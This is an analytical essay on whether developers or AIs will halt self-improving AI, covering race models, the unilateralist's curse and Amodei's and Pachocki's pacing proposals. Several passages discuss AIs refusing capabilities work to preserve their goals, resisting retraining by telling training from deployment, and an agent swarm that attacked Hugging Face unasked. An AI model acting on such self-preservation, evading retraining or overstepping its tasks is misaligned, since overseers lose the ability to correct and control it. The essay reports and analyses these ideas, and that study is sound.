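Several readers objected that an AI could become much more capable without risking its goals. It could run on faster processors, add memory, gain better knowledge of the world or train narrow systems to use as tools. It could also make temporary copies of itself that cannot make further copies, and delete them after each task so that their goals have little time to diverge. Salib replied in the comments on the Alignment Forum version of his essay that his argument concerns improvements that could plausibly change an AI's goals in unplanned ways, and that safer ones probably bring smaller gains. A very large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities anyway, and building better chips could require a factory, which people would notice.

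This makes the claim easier to defend but less reassuring. An AI that declined every risky improvement might still far exceed human ability through safe ones, and might use that ability to make the risky ones safe. Another reader suggested that the AI improve itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib replied that a version whose goals had changed would not want to restore the old one.

A related objection is that aligning a successor may be easier for an AI than aligning AI is for people. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that an AI need only build a slightly more capable successor that it can still trust, using methods that worked on itself. A comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that the AI would have its own program and the process that created it, and could experiment with either. The commenter admits that careful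 self-improvement would be slower than careless self-improvement, but guesses that a lead of a few months could be enough to stay ahead.

An AI can't avoid the problem by modifying itself instead of building a new AI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sees no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. It also notes that an agent that can't write down exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that its successor wants the same thing. Smaller changes make each handover easier, but they require more handovers, and any of them could go wrong. Even if an AI solved the problem, the solution would preserve the AI's own goals. Salib himself recognises that if those goals were bad for people, the pause would end at the worst possible time.

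Some AIs may not care whether they survive. David Manheim considers this possibility in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, but thinks theory and evidence both suggest that current systems tend to preserve themselves. Salib's argument can still apply to an AI that is indifferent to survival. An AI that cares only about bending metal has reason to avoid a successor that prefers casting, but would accept being replaced by one that bent metal better. The argument fails for an AI that doesn't care what happens after it finishes its current task, which is fairly close to the obedient assistant that companies are trying to build.

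Developers could also retrain a model that refuses until they get one that complies, as Manheim concedes. A commenter on his post expected managers to press staff to train out the AI's objections, partly because its best arguments might be hard for people to follow. Another commenter replied that this might not work on an AI that could tell training from real use. If it does work, the AI's self-interest no longer restrains development, and the decision is again the developer's.

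### Why the AI would stop where its designers go on

The older claim is that designers who don't know how to make an AI's goals safe will continue anyway, while Salib claims that an equally ignorant AI would stop. One possible explanation for the difference is that the AI would recognize its own ignorance. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky described a field whose members always had some reason for trying to build AI without understanding intelligence. He wrote that rival schools accused one another of many faults, but never of understanding too little, because they were open to the same criticism.

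That explanation no longer fits very well. Salib reports that the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept developing AI. Recognising the danger was evidently not enough to stop them. Salib suspects that a race is part of the reason.

The AI may also have different stakes from its designers, who can hope to become rich if all goes well. Manheim points out that a model that helps to build its successor is arranging its own replacement. In one tabletop exercise, the players playing misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't expect to control the result. This is weak evidence, since the players were people and probably knew the argument.

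This view depends mostly on the assumption that AIs could trust one another to stop. A commenter on Manheim's post doubted this, arguing that an AI might reason that if it refused, another company's AI would go ahead anyway, and that training would favour AIs that believed their alignment methods were good enough. Someone else replied that more capable AIs would grow more certain of the danger, if it is real, while people's judgement stays about as good as it is now. But an AI that was more certain of the danger would still be in much the same position as its designers unless it expected the other AIs to stop too.

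## The view that competition keeps developers going even when they see the danger

On this view, a developer that fully understands how dangerous its AI is might still continue, because it expects a rival to go ahead if it stops.

The argument is about as old as Yudkowsky's claim about Friendliness. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described a dispute between writers who wanted regulation to slow AI down and enthusiasts who replied that competition between countries would make it fail. The enthusiasts sometimes cited the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman examined how AI differed from that case. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) later argued that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. A country with a few months' lead could start an intelligence explosion and be many technological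 generations ahead before its rivals started theirs. The benefits would go mainly to the winner, while an accident would threaten everyone. Inspectors would have little to look for, since AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and a country that cheated successfully might be too strong to punish.

Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states, but a commenter asked whether to consider a corporate arms race too. The same reasoning applies to companies, at least if the winner gains enough.

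### A race in which every team knows the odds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. In it, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that lowers *s* from 1 to 0.7 raises its score by 0.3 and accepts a 30% chance of disaster if it wins.

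A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

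Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams then all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

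*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5, so both teams knowingly accept a 50% chance of disaster. Both would be better off if both chose complete safety, since each would still win half the time, but a team that did so alone would usually lose.

### The number of rivals and what they know

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weaker teams take more risk. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1.

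If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it could expect a payoff of at most *s* − Δ by winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*

At that level the leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is at its maximum, and 0.6 when enmity is half that.

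The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, more teams make disaster more likely and less enmity makes it less likely. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 4 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

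Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. They thought the teams of their day were close to the top row, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies in 2026 sell competing models and publish test results, so they are probably closer to the bottom row, even if they keep their newest models private.

### Races in which rivals can respond

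In this model each team chooses its safety level once and the race has a single finish, so no team can slow down and wait to see whether a rival does the same. *IAEA Solution* (2022) objects that such models can't show whether the threat of renewed racing would keep both sides restrained. Its own model suggests that a leader could share some technology in return for restraint in the most dangerous research, if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

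*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms are more likely to pace themselves if that risk is high, if safety advances quickly, and if they care a lot about future profits. But under some conditions, permanent racing is the only equilibrium. It can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

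*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the economists Fudenberg and Koh's finding that, in the same kind of race, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. This is a problem for the strongest version of the competition view, since firms that saw a large enough danger would stop racing out of self-interest. Hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. The results probably differ because a team in a one-time race has a reason to cut corners when it learns a rival is close, while a firm holding back in a continuing race needs to see whether its rival is holding back too. The continuing race seems the better comparison, since AI companies release models every few months and can change course in between.

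The models' results are more consistent on the effect of the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

### When a single developer misjudges the danger

A dangerous project can go ahead even if nobody is racing and all the developers want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can start a project that affects all of them. Each estimates whether it would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too high. If the project is in fact harmful, it takes only one such member to start it. With *N* members, each of whom has an independent probability *p* of wrongly deciding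 to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose five developers could each start a self-improving AI that they ought to leave alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten equally cautious developers, that chance rises to 65%.

The 41% figure depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same tests and always reached the same conclusion, the chance would stay at 10%. AI companies read much of the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are presumably related and the true figure would lie in between.

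Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members share their evidence, or that each allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* emphasises that rational agents would make this allowance, so the curse doesn't affect everyone who acts alone. A majority vote would also help, because three of the five developers would have to be wrong at once, which has a probability of only about 0.9%. But a developer that intends to go ahead regardless can ignore the vote.

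A vote among those able to go ahead could also be biased, because it leaves out people who gave up a technology after deciding it was a bad idea. Shulman and Armstrong similarly expected the lead to go to the competitors who were most optimistic or cavalier about the risk.

The same arithmetic makes an agreement to halt less likely if every developer must join. If each of the five developers has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 59%.

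Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress seems to have come from people who defied their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. They add, though, that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession, but history is a poor guide to a project that could kill everyone, since no earlier failure has done so.

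### "If we stop, someone worse will lead"

In a race, developers may agree about the danger and still continue, each thinking that it is better placed than its rivals to avoid a disaster. In 2010, a commenter on *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* thought that a race was bound to happen and that the best way to get the "white hats" there first was to fund them better. In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, where people assume that somebody will eventually build whatever is possible.

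In a hypothetical case, a firm believes that its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that its only rival's has a 15% chance. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 90% chance the rival will continue. Stopping therefore leaves a risk of 0.9 × 15% = 13.5%, which is higher than 10%, so the firm continues. The rival may make the same calculation with the two risks reversed, and then it continues too.

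The two firms can't both be right that they are the safer one. If both actually have a 15% risk, a firm that continues because it thinks its own risk is 10% raises the danger from 13.5% to 15%. More generally, if two firms are equally dangerous, a firm that stops reduces the risk as long as there is any chance the other will stop too.

The answer also changes if the rival is less likely to go ahead. If that probability is only 20%, stopping leaves a risk of 0.2 × 15% = 3%, and the firm should stop even if it is right about being safer. The break-even probability is two thirds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a firm that estimates its rival's determination while racing against it will probably overestimate how hard the rival is to stop.

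The calculation also assumes that by continuing, the firm prevents its rival from building a dangerous AI. If the rival still goes ahead with 90% probability, and either AI could cause the catastrophe, the total risk of continuing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.865, or about 22%. For continuing to be less risky than stopping, the firm would have to reduce the rival's chance of going ahead from 90% to less than 26%. The firm might do this by winning so decisively that the rival gives up, but a small lead in sales would hardly be enough.

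*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that firms race however large the catastrophe would be. In a simplified version of the argument, *V* is what a firm gets by being first, *L* is what it gets by being second, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, and *D* is the harm to each firm if one happens. Being first is worth *V* − *pD* and being second is worth *L* − *pD*. The difference is *V* − *L*, which does not depend on *D*, so the firm behaves as if there were no danger.

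But *D* drops out only because someone is certain to take the same risk. If the rival would go ahead with probability *q*, stopping avoids a catastrophe with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, and the case for stopping grows with *D*. A large danger can therefore deter a firm that thinks stopping might prevent it. The models probably disagree because firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can reduce the risk by slowing down together.

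### How much the winner wins

The incentive to race also depends on how much better it is to finish first than second, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calls *W*. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. A player that stops and still wins faces no risk of catastrophe, while one that races and wins faces a 15% risk.

Suppose that two players are level, and that racing against someone who has stopped raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 75% (a figure chosen here for illustration). If both stop, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. If one races while the other stays stopped, the one who races can expect

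0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × (1 − *W*) = 0.8875 − 0.25*W*

Racing is then better only if *W* is greater than 0.45. Above that level, the players face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced. If *W* is below about 0.18, each would rather stop even if the other races. Between those values, each prefers to do what the other does. Two players in that range would mainly need assurance that the other will stop, which is easier to arrange than getting them to act against their own interests.

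The prize may be smaller than developers assume because rivals can use the leader's models to catch up. Suppose a company trains a model that helps it build a second, which helps it build a third. If it sells access to the third, a competitor can use that model to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first two. Self-improvement would then help the competitor as well as the leader. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise notes that others might copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, so the winner may not take all.

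A leader can try to prevent this. It could keep its best models for internal use, sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders can use them. If automated research needs a lot of computing, a limit on use could slow followers considerably. OpenAI hides its reasoning models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. It has claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on its outputs. But secrecy doesn't protect against the theft of a model's weights, and a company that withholds its best models gives up some of the revenue that made the race worthwhile.

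The fast-follower objection therefore weakens the case for racing but doesn't refute it, because a company might still want a large share of a market that nobody can monopolise. If followers depend on the leader's models, a leader that halts and stops releasing better ones also slows its followers, and the chance that a rival soon goes ahead could be well below 90%.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

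Developers who accept all this may still want to be ahead so that they can slow down later. The formula *s* = Δ/*e* supports this reasoning, because a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions. Shulman and Armstrong also thought that a country with a decisive advantage could use its early AI systems to enforce safety rules, which would give it a chance to "go slow" on later steps, provided that those early systems did not themselves cause a catastrophe.

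A lead in capability may give a developer less time than it seems to. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival when it starts an intelligence explosion. Its AI may soon be far superior to the rival's, but if the company then halts, the rival can reach the same point about three months later, or sooner if it copies some of the company's work. The company therefore has only about three months to pause unless it can stop the rival from continuing.

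Getting ahead also takes time away from safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, luck determines the lead, but real companies have to work for it, and their rivals respond. If racing makes dangerous systems arrive a year earlier and leaves the winner three months ahead, the winner has less time for safety than it would have had without the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, the risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, so a larger lead over the rival gives no protection by itself.

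A lead may also make the other side more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players race in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half and had a higher immediate payoff. The player who got furthest won 100 units of experimental currency, but risked a setback that depended on how often they had chosen the unsafe option. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose it. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when a disaster would harm both. Still, weak teams behave in much the same way in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

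### Investors, customers and staff

Companies also answer to people who could punish them for halting or for continuing. In September 2026, Martin thought that investors mostly discouraged a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week that the companies' leaders called for slower development. Martin expected AI investment to reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP the following year, so a slowdown could affect the whole economy. But the pressure wasn't irresistible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay the company's listing.

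A company that holds back can quickly lose customers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, points out that every week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and attract customers, investors and the best researchers. It also reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but someone who wants the whole industry to slow down may still buy the best product available. Such people can influence a company more easily by voting than by changing what they buy.

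Self-improving AI increases the lead that a company gives its rivals by halting. If a company pauses for a month today, its rivals get about a month ahead, as 80,000 Hours explains. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, the rival might do several months' worth of research in that time and be working faster by the end. OpenAI says that its agents already do about three days of work for each day worked by its human researchers, although a day of agent work may not be worth as much. A company that waits for clearer evidence of danger may therefore find it harder to halt.

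Employees may be the best counterweight, since they know more than customers or investors and a company needs them. Martin attributes some of the new urgency in September to warnings from the companies' own researchers. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, echoed him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a "Race to the Top", in which a safer company sets an example that its rivals have to match. This also depends on people caring which company they work for or buy from.

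However, the employees who care most about safety may leave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions that prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from AI companies in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines came before safety. A resignation can warn the public, but it also leaves the company with a larger share of people who are willing to continue. Staff who stay can still refuse to work on a dangerous model, which is a serious threat as long as the company needs them to build it. Their refusal will matter less as AI takes over more of the work.

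## Slowing down, stopping or carrying on: what developers and their critics propose

In July 2026, employees of the leading Western AI companies signed a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wanted the means to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown, so even someone happy with the current pace could sign.

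By the end of November, people were arguing about whether to slow down at all. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to slow down under common rules, while the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and others wanted them to stop. President Donald Trump opposed broad restrictions, and some people in the industry distrusted anyone who would have the power to impose them.

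### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

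He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people were already proposing one. Models then couldn't deceive people or act coherently on their own, so using them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 could do both, and he called them a gold mine of insight. He believed that another year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Noahpinion points out in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the extra time could also go into precautions outside the companies, such as better security at biology laboratories.

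Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He wanted to start with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would probably need help from governments, because competition law restricts such agreements.

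Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report on the essay, Amodei suggested that these agreements could begin with a ban on clearly dangerous uses of AI. Countries might then test models jointly or limit the speed of self-improvement. He thought a general slowdown or pause was unlikely any time soon, because it would be hard to verify and some country might cheat.

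### Why he rejects a pause, and when he would stop

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

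That sets a high bar for stopping, because a company could find one model too dangerous to use, or postpone the next one, as Anthropic has, and still believe somebody could build a safe model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how he would find out if it couldn't.

Amodei is confident partly because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers do. He rejects the comparison with rolling dice, where the odds are fixed, because developers decide how carefully to train a model, how closely to look inside it, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks a careful company can make AI safer by helping to develop it.

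His "Race to the Top" is meant to spread that care to other companies. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He acknowledges that a company's example has more force when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

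This seems to have worked for embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised after Anthropic did, though Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given them the full access of an employee. A long delay seems less likely to spread this way. A company can host evaluators and still build its next model, but if it delays for long, it could lose the lead that makes others pay attention. Mowshowitz also objects that rivals who want to match Anthropic's safety practices still have to keep up with its models.

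### What the proposed law would require

Amodei doesn't think anyone should rely on AI companies to regulate themselves, and in the November essay he outlined a US law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, explains its five principles. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when their staff start using it, and before its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. A government agency or an approved outside body would test the models and audit the companies, which would have to accept embedded evaluators. A waiting period would limit how soon a new model could help build the next, and models that reached certain capability levels would have to meet corresponding safety and security standards.

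The rules on training and internal use matter most for self-improvement, because a company can have a model improve itself without releasing anything. Amodei rejects a general pause, but he would let government officials stop an individual company from training a model or using it internally if tests revealed an unacceptable risk or the model didn't meet the standards for its level of capability.

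He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing liability for negligence, and companies that obeyed the new rules could still be sued. Hanson objects to a negligence standard because it is hard to say how much care is enough. Detailed safety rules would partly answer that objection, but a court would still have to decide whether a company that had followed all of them should have done more.

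Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and outside testing but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to get around them. He can't see how to specify a risk report that such a company would find difficult to game.

### How the waiting period works

In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. One end is routine work, such as writing code to filter data, for which AI companies have used models for years. The other end is full recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to attempt, so the law needs to draw a line somewhere in between.

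Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a different rule in 2024, that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This would be harder to check than whether a certain number of days had passed, because it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval if an AI did most of the work and people merely signed off on it.

Anthropic is trying out a rule that keeps a model that advances the frontier out of capability research for 14 days after its training ends. The model can work on safety and security during that time if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The delay gives human researchers some time to study the model before it influences the next one. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable frontier models, and to let an agency extend it. The Straits Times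 reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period, and that Amodei thinks even a short one is enough to prevent a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

The exemption could be hard to apply. An agent that makes training more reliable for the sake of safety may also discover how to make it more efficient. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. A company could also get around the word "significantly" by spreading one large improvement over several models, none of which seemed much better than the last.

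Häggström calculates that the voluntary rule, with its 14-day wait for each generation of Claude, would add 84 days before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. He assumes this point is six generations away, which he considers optimistic. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations.

These totals are probably too high, because they assume that nothing useful happens during the wait. Researchers can prepare the next training run with older models, and if they wouldn't have needed the new one in its first two weeks anyway, a 14-day rule costs them nothing. The effect also depends on how long a generation takes. If it takes *T* days and the wait adds *w*, the loop runs at *T*/(*T* + *w*) of its previous speed:

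| Length of a generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 days | 33% | 10% | 7% |

A 14-day wait therefore makes little difference while each generation takes months. It would matter much more if AI cut that time to weeks, which is when people would need the wait most.

### What a minimum time per generation would rule out

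Economists often model an intelligence explosion with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where *A* is the AI's capability and *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects a real machine to become infinitely capable, but the equation might describe part of its rise.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this equation leaves out something important. An AI can't benefit from an improvement until somebody has found it, built it and put it to use, so capability rises in steps. Suppose that round *n* takes time *T*ₙ and adds Δ*A*ₙ to capability. Ord proves that there is a singularity only if

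*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so the time per round must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, the total still grows without limit. No gain in capability can make up for rounds that take too long.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, they have completed infinitely many doublings.

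Ord's theorem implies that a fixed waiting period would rule out a singularity if it applied to every round. If each of Solomonoff's rounds included a 60-day wait, computers would be only 8 times as fast after four years. But later rounds would take little more than 60 days each, so speed would double about six times a year, making computers about 64 times faster each year.

Growth could be faster still if each round brought a larger gain than the last. Suppose capability starts at 1 and every round adds the square of its current value. It then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and the sixth round takes it past 10 trillion. With a 90-day wait per round, those six rounds could take as little as 540 days. The numbers don't correspond to any real measure of intelligence, but they show that a minimum time per round guarantees little by itself.

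Ord also considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, so a law against a singularity would probably have little effect. The waiting period would be useful mainly if it kept generations from shrinking from months to days. Even then, it might miss some rounds of improvement if it starts only when a company finishes training a new model. Ord notes that an AI could also fine-tune its own weights or improve its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

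Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But a control rod absorbs neutrons, which lowers *k* in Yudkowsky's sense. A waiting period only lengthens the time between improvements, much as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. That delay gave Fermi time to stop the pile, but he still had to know when to stop it.

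### Pachocki's thresholds

A waiting period ends after a set number of days unless an agency extends it, even if researchers have learned nothing from the new model. On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed limits that would stay in force until developers had achieved a specific result. He suggested defining these limits partly by how well a model predicts text.

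Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Developers test it on text that it hasn't seen. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its score over *n* tokens is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower is better on both measures. OpenAI published values of *L*, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in this formula, the probability that a model typically gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45%.

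These small gains came with large changes in what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, while models scoring below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at those scores. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, one model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another when an upgrade raised its score to about 0.76. Pachocki thought the same could happen in AI research as soon as 2027.

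Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. Eventually, he wants them to agree on a series of limits. One possible requirement is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki gave neither a value for the first limit nor a date, but he expected new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants. As of 23 November, no companies had made an agreement.

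Mint's *Explained* reports that perplexity has weaknesses as a limit, several of which Pachocki acknowledged. Companies test on different data, and OpenAI's scores come from a sample of its own internal code. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and a tiny improvement near that score could mean a large increase in intelligence.

The most serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. A model that reasons at length before it answers can be far more capable without predicting text any better. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. To address this, Pachocki proposes using other measurements as well. A limit on computing power alone would also be inadequate, because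 better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same computing power.

If developers never reached the agreed milestone, Pachocki's limit would become an indefinite stop. In that respect he is closer than Amodei to the people who want to stop now, but he assumes that developers can choose a limit that comes before the danger.

### The case for stopping

Häggström doesn't think they can. After Amodei's first essay, he compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. After the second essay, he decided that he had been too generous and that 85 km/h was more accurate. By the formula for the waiting period, slowing from 90 to 85 km/h is equivalent to adding a 14-day wait to a generation of 238 days.

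If each new generation of AI had a hypothetical 5% chance of being the one that developers can't control, the chance of losing control within six generations would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That chance is the same whether a generation takes six months or nine. Slowing down reduces it only if people use the time to make each generation safer. Halving the risk per generation to 2.5% would lower the total to about 14%.

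In response to OpenAI's figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. This supports Häggström on one point, because if dangerous abilities arrive just as unexpectedly, a developer could cross into danger before anyone had thought to test for it.

Amodei would presumably reply that researchers learn more about how to control models by working with more capable ones. That was his reason for dismissing a pause in 2023. But he also thinks that researchers still have an enormous amount to learn from the models of 2026, and developers could study those without building more capable ones. His comparison with bacteria is therefore a much weaker argument against stopping now. He could still argue that future models will have faults that present ones don't show, but that is also a reason to be afraid of building them.

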